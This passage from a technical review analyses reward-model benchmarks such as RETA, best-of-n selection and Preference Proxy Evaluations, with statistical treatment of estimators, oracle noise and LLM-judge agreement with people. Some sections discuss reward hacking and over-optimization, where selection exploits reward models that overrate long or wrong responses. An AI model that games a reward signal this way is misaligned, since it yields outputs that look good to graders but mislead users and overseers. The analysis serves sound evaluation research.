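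The pool-pair figures for RAFT-3B and Pythia are also odd. Both models rank fewer than 43% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet they pick better-than-average responses. Chen and colleagues also report a hit rate, the percentage of the 64 responses the oracle scores highest that appear among a reward model's highest-ranked ones. RAFT-3B has 36.5% of these 64 in its top quarter and 67.8% in its top half, where chance would give 25% and 50%. These figures imply that it ranks one of the 64 above a response outside that group in roughly 63% of cases. Such pairs make up 38% of the total, so to end up at 42.8% overall, RAFT-3B would have to be right on only about 31% of the remaining pairs. A difference in how the pool-pair figures were calculated seems more likely, since RAFT-3B is right on 61% of the fresh pairs, although a reward model could in principle find good responses and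 order the rest almost backwards.

### How much ten models can show

Ten models are a small sample, and five of them are versions of one recipe, so the difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.94 could easily be due to chance.

The win rates also fall into three groups. Starling is alone at the top with 32.88%, six models lie between 29.95% and 30.78%, and the remaining three lie between 27.09% and 27.64%. Any measure that separates these groups gets a high correlation, however it orders the models within them. Among the middle six, RETA's correlation with the win rate falls to 0.54, while that of accuracy on fresh pairs is still 0.89. But the true order of those six is uncertain. Each win rate is based on at most 6,400 verdicts (64 responses to each of 100 prompts), and even if these were all independent, a rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, when the six rates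 span only 0.8 points.

The low correlation for test accuracy is just as fragile, because it depends on two models, RAFT-3B and Starling. Without them, test accuracy and the win rate have a rank correlation of 0.81. RAFT-3B may have seen test pairs. Starling is unusual because, according to Berkeley-Nest, it started from Llama2-7B-Chat, which is this benchmark's reference policy, and learned from a dataset based on the preferences of GPT-4, a version of which is the oracle.

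Starling's training therefore exposed it to the oracle's preferences, and its base model wrote the responses. It ranks first on every measure judged by GPT-4 and eighth on the only one that uses people's choices. Starling may be the best judge of good responses, and the old human comparisons may be a noisy test on unfamiliar text. Alternatively, it may reproduce GPT-4's preferences, including any that people don't share. The published results can't distinguish these explanations, since nobody asked people to rate the responses that Starling ranks highest.

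Deberta-0.3B is a more convincing success for RETA. It ranks sixth on test accuracy but second on RETA and third on win rate, despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter models.

### Stricter selection changes the order

RETA(1/4) describes a fairly loose selection, and the RETA curves show what happens under a stricter one.

Starling's curve stays high over a wide range, but Deberta-0.3B's is higher for fractions above about a third, so the smaller model is the better choice for discarding the worse half of a pool. As the fraction η shrinks towards zero, the curves of Deberta, RM5H-7B and Ziya-7B turn down. With these three models, a developer would do better to draw from a wider fraction than to take the top-ranked response.

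The hit rates show the same difference. Of the responses in Starling's top quarter, 46% are also in the oracle's top quarter, and the figure rises to 50% for Starling's top eighth. For Ziya it is 36% in both cases, so halving the selected fraction does not increase the share that are also among the oracle's top responses.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Deberta has too few parameters to tell the best responses apart. That fits its good coarse selection and poor fine selection, but size can't be the only cause, because RM5H and Ziya have 7 billion parameters and also decline. Deberta also differs from most of the others in architecture and training data.

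RM5H offers a cleaner comparison because it differs from RMv3 only in its five heads and how training updates them. It is at least as good as RMv3 down to η = 1/32 and worse below that. This threshold corresponds to the top 8 of 256 responses, a selection pressure of 3.5 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 86. A developer who adopted the five-head design based on RETA(1/4) might therefore get worse responses than with RMv3 when using best-of-200. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of reward hacking, but they warn that the curves become noisier at the far right of the plot, where each point is based on only a few responses per prompt.

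The ensemble, RMEns-3x7B, stays close to the best of its three members at every η. At η = 1/4, its RETA is 1.0555, barely above the members' average of 1.0551. It is unclear whether the ensemble helps more at the very top. On mean reciprocal rank, a measure from search-engine research, its first-ranked responses score 0.122, while its members average 0.102 and the best of them scores 0.121. But its second-ranked responses score lower than those of any member, so this is weak evidence that averaging protects against responses that only one model overrates. Deberta falls from second on RETA(1/4) to seventh on mean reciprocal rank, for both first-ranked and second-ranked responses.

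An ensemble of three similar models can't correct mistakes that all three make, and it takes three times as much computation as a single model. Its main benefit here is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which of the three is best.

### Two-turn conversations

The second benchmark uses MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks that test how well a chatbot follows instructions, reasons and does mathematics. Chen and colleagues chose 20 of them, again for diversity, and had Llama2-7B-Chat produce 256 pairs of answers to each. GPT-4 graded each conversation as a whole, with moderate emphasis on the second answer. The labels cost $64.

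Starling was first again, but most other results changed. Ziya-7B rose from eighth on ordinary requests to second. Several reward models did no better than a random draw, and some did worse. The ensemble and the five heads no longer helped.

Chen and colleagues included Ziya partly because it performed competently on MT-bench, which makes its rise less surprising. One possible explanation for the failures is that a reward model trained on everyday requests gets little practice in recognising correct calculations. If it also scores fluent, thorough answers highly, it may rank confident mistakes first. An ensemble whose members were trained on the same comparisons would have the same gap. Chen and colleagues did not examine which responses the models overrated, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

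The averages are also less certain because there are only a fifth as many prompts. If results vary as much between prompts as in the first benchmark, the standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times as large. A value slightly below 1 could therefore be due to chance. The change in Ziya's position still shows that RETA depends on the combination of reward model, prompts and reference policy, so developers should measure it on the tasks they will use the reward model for.

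### Later use

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these results, and no other group seems to have used RETA on newer reward models. Chen and colleagues planned to study whether reward models with a higher RETA also give better results in RLHF, and whether developers could train a reward model to maximise RETA directly. Neither study seems to have been published. The closest later work is the tail excess of Gui, Shao and colleagues.

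Reward model benchmarks have instead moved towards new accuracy tests, which their designers check against practical use. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues (2026) collected new human prompts and measured how well benchmark scores match the results of best-of-n selection and PPO training.

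## How stable the estimates are and how far the oracle can be trusted

Starling-7B led Deberta-0.3B by only 0.0018 on RETA(1/4). A gap this small could disappear with new responses or prompts, and even a stable gap would mean little if GPT-4's grades differ from what people want. More labels reduce sampling error, but they don't correct consistent errors in GPT-4's grades.

### Estimating a best-of-n mean from one pool

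We can compute a best-of-n mean for every n from a single pool by counting the subsets that each response wins, as in the wine-stain example. Nakano and colleagues do this in three steps for a pool of N labeled responses.

1. Sort the pool by the reward model's score, from the lowest (i = 1) to the highest (i = N).
2. Multiply the oracle score of the response at position i by C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
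3. Add up the products, then average the sums over prompts.

Each response's weight is the fraction of size-n subsets in which it ranks highest. The response ranked i-th from the bottom is highest when the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. Each subset is a set of n independent draws from the reference policy, so the expected oracle score of its top-ranked response equals the true best-of-n value. Averaging over all subsets preserves this expectation, so the estimator is unbiased for every n.

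The best-of-n estimate is unbiased, but it can be imprecise when n is large relative to the pool size N, because the top-ranked response has a weight of n/N. In a pool of 256, that response accounts for 4% of a best-of-10 estimate, half of a best-of-128 estimate, and all of a best-of-256 estimate.

### Estimating RETA by resampling

Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure for RETA.

1. Draw n responses at random from the N labeled ones.
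2. Average the oracle scores of the fraction η of this draw that the reward model ranks highest. If ηn isn't a whole number, a correction based on the responses at the cutoff covers the remainder.
3. Repeat this 200 times, average the results and divide by the mean oracle score of the whole pool.
4. Do the same for every n from 3N^(2/3) to 5N^(2/3), which is about 121 to 202 when N is 256, and average over these values of n and over the prompts.

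They present the choice of n as a trade-off between bias and variance. The cutoff between the top fraction and the rest is hard to estimate from a small draw, which favours a large n. But at n = N, only one draw without repeats is possible, so the estimate depends entirely on that sample. In their plots, the estimate sometimes became unstable above n = 250, which they take as evidence that resampling is necessary.

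However, resampling can't add information, because every draw reuses the same 256 labels. A simpler alternative is to average the oracle scores of the top 64 responses. If oracle scores rise linearly with rank, the expected mean of the top quarter of n draws understates the gain over the average response by a fraction 1/(n+1). This error is 0.4% for n = 256 and 0.6% for n = 160, the middle of the range. On a RETA gain of 0.06, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.0004, too small to matter.

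The benefit of resampling is just as small. Resampling gives some weight to responses just below the top 64 and takes some from those just above the cutoff, which lowers the standard error by roughly 2% to 4%. The exact reduction depends on whether a draw may contain the same response twice, which the paper doesn't specify. The instability above n = 250 shows that neighbouring values of n give slightly different estimates, but not that smaller draws are more accurate.

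Chen and colleagues base the exponent 2/3 on research into the m-out-of-n bootstrap, in which a statistician draws small samples from a larger one to learn how much an estimate varies. In *Variance Estimation for Sample Quantiles Using the m out of n Bootstrap*, Cheung and Lee (2005) used this method to estimate the variance of a sample quantile, such as the cutoff score of the top quarter. RETA is a different quantity, the average of everything above the cutoff. In *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of the Bootstrap Under Arbitrary Resampling Size*, Arcones (2003) found that the best resample size for bootstrapping an ordinary mean is of the same order as the full sample.

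Even for quantiles, the theory was incomplete when Chen and colleagues relied on it. *Small Resamples, Sharp Guarantees* says that rigorous guarantees for this use of the bootstrap had been elusive, and aims to prove some. The literature therefore doesn't show that the range from 121 to 202 is best for RETA. Cheung and Lee found the accuracy of their method fairly insensitive to the resample size. The choice also seems harmless for RETA, where a tester could use the plain top-64 mean with almost no loss.

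### Best against second-best

Chen and colleagues' main argument for RETA is that best-of-n is unstable. They compared the usual curve with a second-best-of-n curve, which uses the response the reward model ranks second, and the two differed considerably. They call this result counter-intuitive and conclude that a single ranked response can't give a stable measure.

The numerical evidence uses two ranking measures. Let r be the oracle's rank for the response that a reward model picked. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1/r over prompts, and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) here averages 1/log₂(1 + r). On NDCG, RM5H-7B is seventh of ten when the test uses each model's first choices and second when it uses their second choices. The ensemble RMEns-3x7B falls from second to sixth with the same change. No other model moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation between the two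 orders is 0.67, so the orders are similar overall.

Both measures are much more fragile than a best-of-n mean. RM5H's mean reciprocal rank rises from 0.051 for first choices to 0.094 for second choices, a total of 4.3 points over 100 prompts. A response that the oracle ranks first adds a full point, so about four lucky choices could produce the whole rise. The same response would add only half a point if the oracle ranked it second, even by the slightest margin.

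Such near-ties were common. The oracle's second choices have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.725 and an NDCG of 0.797. Without ties, a second choice would always get 0.5 and 0.63. Both published figures match what we would see if the oracle gave its two best responses equal scores for 45 of the 100 prompts. A best-of-n mean averages the oracle's scores directly, so it doesn't exaggerate tiny differences between good responses.

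The best-of-n and second-best-of-n curves can also differ without any noise, because they weight the ranking differently. Both average g(u), the mean oracle score at rank u. Best-of-n uses the weight n u^(n−1), which is largest at the top rank, u = 1. Second-best-of-n uses n(n−1) u^(n−2) (1−u), which is zero at u = 1. A fault confined to the highest ranks therefore affects the best-of-n curve much more than the second-best-of-n curve.

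In the constructed case, where 1% of responses are faulty, the best of 100 is faulty 63% of the time. The second-best is faulty only 26% of the time, because that requires at least two faulty responses in the sample. The table gives mean qualities with no sampling error. It also includes a weak reward model whose correlation with quality is 0.3.

| Reward model | Best of 100 | Second-best of 100 |
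|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.6, no faults | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| Correlation 0.6, 1% faulty | −0.08 | 0.76 |
| Correlation 0.3, no faults | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The weak model beats the faulty one on first choices and loses on second choices. A developer who plans to use best-of-100 needs to know about this reversal, and an average over the top quarter would hide it.

RM5H might have such a fault. Its second choices did better than its first, and its RETA curve fell below that of RMv3-7B for η under 1/32. But both observations come from the same labels, so they don't confirm each other. A fresh pool of responses would help settle this, since a real fault would probably appear again, unlike a chance result.

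### How many responses an estimate rests on

Chen and colleagues are right that estimates from the extreme top are noisy. If each oracle score equals g(u) plus an independent deviation with variance σ², a weighted average of the scores has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. An equal average of k responses has variance σ²/k, so the effective number of responses in a weighted average is one divided by the sum of the squared weights.

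For the top-η mean, ηN responses each have weight 1/(ηN), and the effective number is ηN. For best-of-n, the weight at rank u is about n u^(n−1)/N, and the sum of squares is approximately

(1/N) ∫ n² u^(2n−2) du = n²/(N(2n−1)), from 0 to 1.

The effective number is therefore about N(2n−1)/n². This approximation is good when n is much smaller than N but too high otherwise, so the table also gives the value calculated from the exact weights.

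| Estimate from 256 responses | Pressure (nats) | Approximate effective number | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 112 | 111 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 49 | 48 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 8 | 7 |
| Best-of-128 | 3.86 | 4 | 3 |
| Top quarter | 1.39 | 64 | 64 |
| Top 1/64 | 4.16 | 4 | 4 |

Reusing the pool makes the estimate more precise. Splitting 256 responses into separate groups of 64 would give only four winners, while the estimator of Nakano and colleagues is as precise as an average over seven winners. Still, a best-of-128 estimate is only as precise as three labels per prompt, compared with 64 for RETA(1/4).

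Most of this difference comes from how hard each rule selects. A top fraction with the same selection pressure as best-of-128 would contain only 5.4 of the 256 responses. Widening that fraction to the top quarter multiplies the effective number of responses by 12, while weighting responses equally instead of using the best-of-n weights multiplies it by 1.8. At the selection pressure of RETA(1/4), equal weighting gives an effective number of 64, compared with 48 for the best-of-n weights.

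In a very large pool, this advantage settles at a fixed value. For large n, best-of-n and a draw from the top η have equal pressure when n is about e/η. Best-of-n then has about 2N/n = 2ηN/e effective responses. The top-η mean has e/2, or about 1.36, times as many, which makes its standard error about 14% lower. However, RETA(1/64) is still nearly as noisy as best-of-128.

A more stable estimate can be less useful for telling reward models apart. For example, suppose a tester compares the constructed reward model with 1% faulty responses to the faultless one with the same pairwise accuracy, using 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. Their top-quarter means differ by about 1.5 standard errors, so the tester could easily miss the difference, but their best-of-64 means differ by about 16. Stricter selection makes the estimate noisier, but in this case the difference between the models grows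 much faster than the noise.

The most direct way to reduce noise at large n is to use a larger pool of responses. For best-of-128 to match the 64 effective responses of RETA(1/4), a tester would need about 4,160 responses per prompt. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4 labels, labeling that many responses for each of 100 prompts would cost about $3,200 instead of $199. A gold reward model makes such pools affordable. Aouad and colleagues had 8,192 test responses per prompt, enough for 15 effective responses at n = 1,000.

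### Prompts vary too

Perfect estimates for 100 prompts would still leave open how the reward models do on other prompts. If a reward model's true ratio T(η)/m varies between prompts with standard deviation τ, then over Q prompts RETA has a variance of about

τ²/Q + σ²/(ηNQ),

where σ now measures the deviations of oracle scores as a share of the prompt's mean. The second term depends only on the total number of labels, NQ. The first depends only on the number of prompts. For a fixed budget, it is therefore better to use more prompts with fewer responses each, as long as the pools remain large enough for the intended selection. RETA(1/4) would work well with 64 responses to each of 400 prompts, whereas a test of best-of-128 needs large pools.

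This formula assumes prompts sampled at random. Chen and colleagues chose theirs for diversity, so unusual requests probably count for more than they would in everyday use.

Testers should compare two reward models prompt by prompt. Suppose one has ratios of 1.40 and 0.90 on two prompts, and the other has 1.38 and 0.88. Each model's ratios vary widely between prompts, but the first model is ahead by 0.02 on both. Separate error bars for each model, as in the plots of Chen and colleagues, don't show this consistency. The standard error of the difference does, and testers can calculate it from the per-prompt differences.

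The published averages allow a rough check of Starling's lead over Deberta, which is 0.0018 (1.0626 against 1.0608). A perfect ranking of normally distributed scores gains 1.27 standard deviations in the top quarter, so the oracle's own gain of 0.184 suggests that oracle scores have a standard deviation of about 14.5% of the prompt's mean. Over 100 prompts, a model's top quarters contain 6,400 responses, which gives its RETA a standard error of about 0.0017 from the sampling of responses alone.

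When two models select the same response, that response doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If Starling and Deberta share half of their top-ranked responses, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0017. Their gap of 0.0018 is then about one standard error, and chance would produce a gap between two equally good models at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Differences between prompts add uncertainty, so these results can't show which model is better. Starling's lead of 0.0236 over Ziya-7B is about 14 times this standard error, so Starling would probably still lead in a new sample of responses to the same prompts.

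### Random errors in the oracle's grades

If the oracle grades some responses too high and others too low, the errors cancel in a top-η mean or a best-of-n mean, because the reward model's choices don't depend on the oracle's errors. Such noise makes these means less precise without shifting them, but it does shift pairwise accuracy. If a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and the oracle reverses 20% of the verdicts at random, the measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

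Averaging ten GPT-4 grades per response cuts the variance of the random grading error to a tenth. It doesn't remove mistakes that the oracle makes every time, so ten similar grades can all be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

### Biases that the oracle and the reward model share

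A consistent bias in the oracle matters most when the reward model shares it. Suppose the oracle's score is quality plus half of the response's length, where quality and length are independent and measured in standard deviations. Reward model A scores 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × length. Reward model B ignores length, and its score correlates 0.7 with quality.

| Selection | A: true quality | A: oracle score | B: true quality | B: oracle score |
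|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.50 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

B selects better responses than A, but the oracle scores A's higher, and its overestimate of A grows from 0.62 to 1.00 as selection becomes stricter. More prompts, responses or grades would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Length is a realistic example. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) cites earlier findings that language-model judges favour long responses, and includes length as a separate variable when it analyses what makes an argument score well. A tester can also account for length by comparing responses of similar length. But some longer answers are better because they contain more, and this correction would remove that advantage along with the bias.

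*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two other known faults. In pairwise comparisons, judges can favour a response because of its position. Chen and colleagues avoided this for RETA by grading each response in its own prompt. Judges also favour their own writing, and later work links this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. Separate grading doesn't remove this preference, which is a particular concern for a reward model like Starling because it learned from GPT-4's preferences before GPT-4 judged it.

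A second reward model used as the oracle has much the same weakness. Nakano and colleagues used a validation reward model, trained on a separate part of their comparisons, to predict how people would rate best-of-n answers. Its predictions were good up to n = 64, but they expected it to overestimate human preference at large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. Training the two models on separate data keeps them from sharing errors that come from particular examples, but they can still share errors that come from having the same annotators or a similar design.

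### An inflated ceiling

Because the oracle selects responses it happens to overrate, random errors inflate its apparent gain. For normally distributed quality and noise, the inflation depends only on the share of the score variance that is noise. If that share is 20%, the oracle's apparent gain is 12% larger than the gain from a perfect ranking by true quality, and 25% larger than the true gain from its own selection. A reward model that achieves 60% of the possible gain then appears to achieve 54%.

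Starling's share of the oracle's gain was 34.0%. Noise in GPT-4's averaged grades inflates the oracle's gain, so the corrected share would be 35.9% if noise made up 10% of their variance and 40.7% if it made up 30%. The reward models would keep the same order, since each one's gain is divided by the same oracle gain, but they would all be closer to the oracle. To avoid the inflation, a tester can rank the responses by five of the ten grades and score them by the average of the other five. This removes only the effect of random noise, because a bias that affects every grade is present in both halves.

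Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured the same effect in a related problem. They collected ten answers per question from each of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and asked how accurate an ideal selector would be if it sent each question to the most suitable model. For each question, the usual calculation picks the model with the most correct answers out of ten and reports its success rate on those same ten answers. This overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%.

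In Fowler and colleagues' simplest model, all L language models are equally good at a question and each has G graded answers with standard deviation σ. The inflation is then roughly σ√(2 log L/G), so halving it takes four times as many answers. It disappears for questions that every model always gets right or always gets wrong, because chance doesn't affect those results. This may be why the average was so much smaller than the maximum. The estimates are somewhat uncertain because they had to extrapolate the true ceiling from only ten answers. Their figures also don't transfer directly to RETA, where chance affects the oracle's grades rather than the models' answers.

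### How well model judges agree with people

Language-model judges have improved since GPT-4 graded the RETA benchmark, but the results of recent comparisons with people vary greatly by task. Several of these comparisons use the majority judgment of a group.

| Source | What they judged | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Whether a response violates a given rubric | 86.7% | 88.9% |
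| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) | Overall preference, judged by experts | 75.3% (majority) | – |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | Which argument is more persuasive | 72.0% (majority) | 56.0% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) | Which research idea is better, ties allowed | 63.7% and 65.0% | 44.0% |

Judges do well when the criteria are explicit. On open-ended questions of taste, people often disagree, and the judge can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Higher agreement doesn't make the judge better than a person. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found the same pattern and warned that the comparison is uneven, because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual opinions.

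A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each person independently chooses the generally preferred answer 70% of the time. Two people then agree in 58% of cases. A judge exactly as reliable as one person agrees with the majority of three people 61% of the time, and a judge that always chooses the generally preferred answer agrees with that majority 78% of the time. A fair comparison measures both the judge and a left-out person against the majority of the others.

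Ties also affect agreement figures. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the judges GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 directly contradicted people in 10.0% and 7.3% of comparisons, and people directly contradicted each other in 10.0%. Most disagreements were therefore about whether either idea was better. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which pairs of people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded.

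Raw agreement can also look good by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where the chance agreement follows from how often each judge uses each label. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, GPT-5-Thinking matched the expert majority in 75.3% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.9%, but their κ values were 0.44 and 0.27. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, so Gemini's nearly equal score reflects much less skill.

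κ can mislead in the other direction when one label is very common. If two judges each answer "yes" 95% of the time, they agree in 90.5% of cases by chance, and observed agreement of 92% gives a κ of only 0.16. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) met this problem with some of its labels and examined the actual disagreements alongside the statistics. That seems sensible for reward model tests too, since a few disagreements about top-ranked responses matter more than many about mediocre ones.

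Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time reach 78% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 70% if their errors are identical. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed exactly in 82.0% of comparisons, far more often than either agreed with people. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, found that a majority vote of eight judges predicted people's choices less well than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the majority of three judges matched the experts in 69.2% of cases, less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with people better than one large judge did.

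### Checking the oracle where it matters

All these agreement figures are averages over ordinary responses or pairs, but a reward model test depends on the oracle's judgments of top-ranked responses, where any responses the reward model overrates are concentrated. An oracle could agree with people on 85% of all pairs and still overrate the same rare responses as the reward model, just as a reward model can overrate them despite high pairwise accuracy.

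An experiment by Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, shows how much can depend on the oracle. For every two reward models, out of ten, they selected the ten response pairs on which the models' preferences differed most, 450 pairs in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which response was better. The best reward model agreed with this oracle on 91.6% of its pairs. The worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed on 24.9%, although it had done much better on RewardBench 2.

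The low figure comes from pairs selected because two reward models disagree on them, so it doesn't mean that this reward model is usually wrong. The oracle can agree with only one of the two models when they prefer opposite responses, so the average agreement must be close to 50%. For the ten models it is 49.9%. Luo and colleagues interpret the new ranking as evidence of how well the models generalise. The ranking would also change if the oracle had unusual preferences, since each verdict on a contested pair raises one model's agreement and lowers another's.

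People may not settle such cases either. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked seven people about 23 response pairs, 21 of which it had selected because model judges disagreed about them. Agreement between the raters ranged from 40% to 100% across pairs. Because of how the pairs were selected, these figures don't describe typical pairs, but they show that some contested pairs have no answer that most people would accept.

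A tester can check the oracle with a modest number of human votes if people judge the responses that the reward model selects. For each of 400 prompts, people could compare the model's best-of-n choice with a random response from the same pool, without knowing which is which, and the oracle could judge the same pairs. The human win rate would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. If the oracle preferred the selected response in 70% of pairs and people in only 55%, most of the apparent gain would come from the oracle's errors.

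## Best-of-K on questions with checkable answers, and its link to training results

Human votes and GPT-4 grades cost money for every new pool of responses, but a program can check answers to questions with known solutions almost for free. In October 2024, Frick and colleagues used such questions in a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They also trained language models with the reward models they had tested and asked people to compare the results, a step the RETA study had left for later. Their best-of-K is the same rule as best-of-n, with K as the number of samples.

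### The pool and the filter

The prompts come from five benchmarks, MMLU Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each answered up to 500 prompts per benchmark, with 32 responses per prompt. Each benchmark's own check, such as a set of unit tests for a program, marked every response right or wrong. After filtering, Frick and colleagues kept about 128 prompts for each combination of language model and benchmark, for a total of 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

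Best-of-32 has a selection pressure of 2.5 nats, compared with 1.4 for RETA(1/4). Best-of-32 is enough to expose the fault in the constructed case, where mean quality peaks at 0.76 and falls to 0.63 by n = 32.

The filter removed prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct responses, with exceptions for benchmarks that offer few answer options. At 32 responses per prompt, this leaves prompts with 4 to 28 correct responses. Every remaining prompt therefore has at least one correct response, so a perfect reward model would score 100% at K = 32.

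PPE scores are useful for comparing reward models, but because of the filter, they don't show how much selection would help on an ordinary mix of questions. Suppose 300 of 500 prompts pass the filter, and selection raises accuracy on them by 10 percentage points. If selection makes no difference on the other 200, the gain over the whole benchmark is only 6 points.

The filter also excludes some of the worst failures. If 31 of 32 responses are correct and the reward model ranks the wrong one first, best-of-32 turns a 97% chance of success into a certain failure. The upper limit of 90% removes such prompts, so PPE can miss a reward model that overrates rare mistakes on questions the language model usually gets right.

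Unlike GPT-4's grades, an answer check used as an oracle gives the same result every time and is unaffected by length or tone. But it can pass a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning, which is one reason Frick and colleagues give for the lower limit of 10%. That limit does little to exclude lucky guesses on GPQA, where the prompts list four options and blind guessing is right 25% of the time. This may partly explain why even the best reward model separates right from wrong answers poorly on GPQA.

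### Three measures of the curve, and one of the whole ranking

Frick and colleagues plot the share of correct picks against K, from 1 to 32, and summarise the curve in three ways.

- The maximum score is the highest point anywhere on the curve.
- The end score is the value at K = 32.
- The error compares the reward model's pick with the best response available in the same sample. With y = 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, it is the expected value of (y_best − y_pick)², averaged over all 32 values of K.

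Since y is either 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when the reward model fails to select an available correct response and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the average gap between the reward model's curve and that of a perfect selector.

A small invented pool shows how the measures differ. Suppose a reward model ranks five responses in the order wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong.

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
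|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks a correct response | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Sample contains a correct response | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |

The maximum score is 50%, the end score is 0%, and the error, which is the average of the gaps, is 0.5. This reward model looks mildly useful by its maximum score, but it fails completely under the strictest selection, as the end score shows.

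The fourth measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, covers the whole ranking. For every possible score cutoff, the curve plots the share of correct responses above the cutoff against the share of wrong ones above it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. In the example, the correct response ranks higher in four of the six right-wrong pairs, for an AUC of 0.67, even though the top-ranked response is wrong.

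Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This matters because they pool responses to different prompts. Within a single prompt, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change. One drawback is that a single extreme score squeezes the prompt's other scores towards one end of the scale.

### Falling scores on programming problems

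If a best-of-K curve's end score is below its maximum, the curve peaked before K = 32. This is true of all 14 reward models in PPE. The table shows six of them, with scores averaged over the five benchmarks and four language models.

| Reward model | Maximum | End score | Fall (points) | AUC on MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67.1% | 64.2% | 2.9 | 0.661 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 61.1% | 57.7% | 3.4 | 0.710 |
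| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61.5% | 57.6% | 3.9 | 0.506 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60.9% | 55.3% | 5.6 | 0.464 |
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 53.5% | 47.6% | 5.9 | 0.400 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 49.4% | 39.0% | 10.4 | 0.330 |

A small gap between a curve's maximum and its end score is weak evidence of over-optimization. The maximum is the highest of 32 points, so chance variation pushes it up. Each curve covers one language model and one benchmark and uses only about 128 prompts, so an end score near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

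The larger falls seem to come mainly from the programming benchmark, MBPP Plus, where Frick and colleagues report that many reward models over-optimize. Four of the 14 models have an AUC below 0.5 on it, so they tend to score wrong programs above correct ones. The same four have the largest average falls.

The maximum score doesn't show this problem. There is no selection at K = 1, so every reward model starts from the same score, and its maximum can't be lower than that. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours long responses, has a maximum of 56.8% on MBPP Plus. Its AUC there is 0.330, so it almost certainly peaks at K = 1, which puts the starting score at about 56% or 57%. Nemotron-4-340B has nearly the same maximum, 56.7%, but it is close to random on these programs, while selecting for length clearly lowers the score. Only the end score and the error can distinguish a useless reward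 model from a harmful one.

A change to the prompts may have made the programming test harder for reward models. Some language models wrote nearly identical programs 32 times, so Frick and colleagues asked them to add comments explaining each part of the code. The responses became longer and more varied, but a reward model could then prefer an incorrect program for its clear comments.

The failures that Gui, Shao and colleagues found were also on programming problems, but their setup is so similar to PPE's that the two findings may not be independent.

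### People's votes on pairs

Correctness is only part of what people want, so PPE also includes the 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes from the first section, which compare responses by 20 language models. Excluding ties, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes. NaiveVerbosityModel agreed with 59.8%, more than several real reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B. But when people chose the shorter response, it agreed with them only 6.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for Athene-RM-70B.

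Frick and colleagues also used each reward model's verdicts to rank the 20 language models and compared that ranking with the one from people's votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest pairwise accuracy, 56.6%, but its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's. Each language model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so many individual mistakes cancel out in the ranking, which doesn't happen in the same way when a reward model chooses between two responses to one prompt.

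### Nine reward models, nine trained policies

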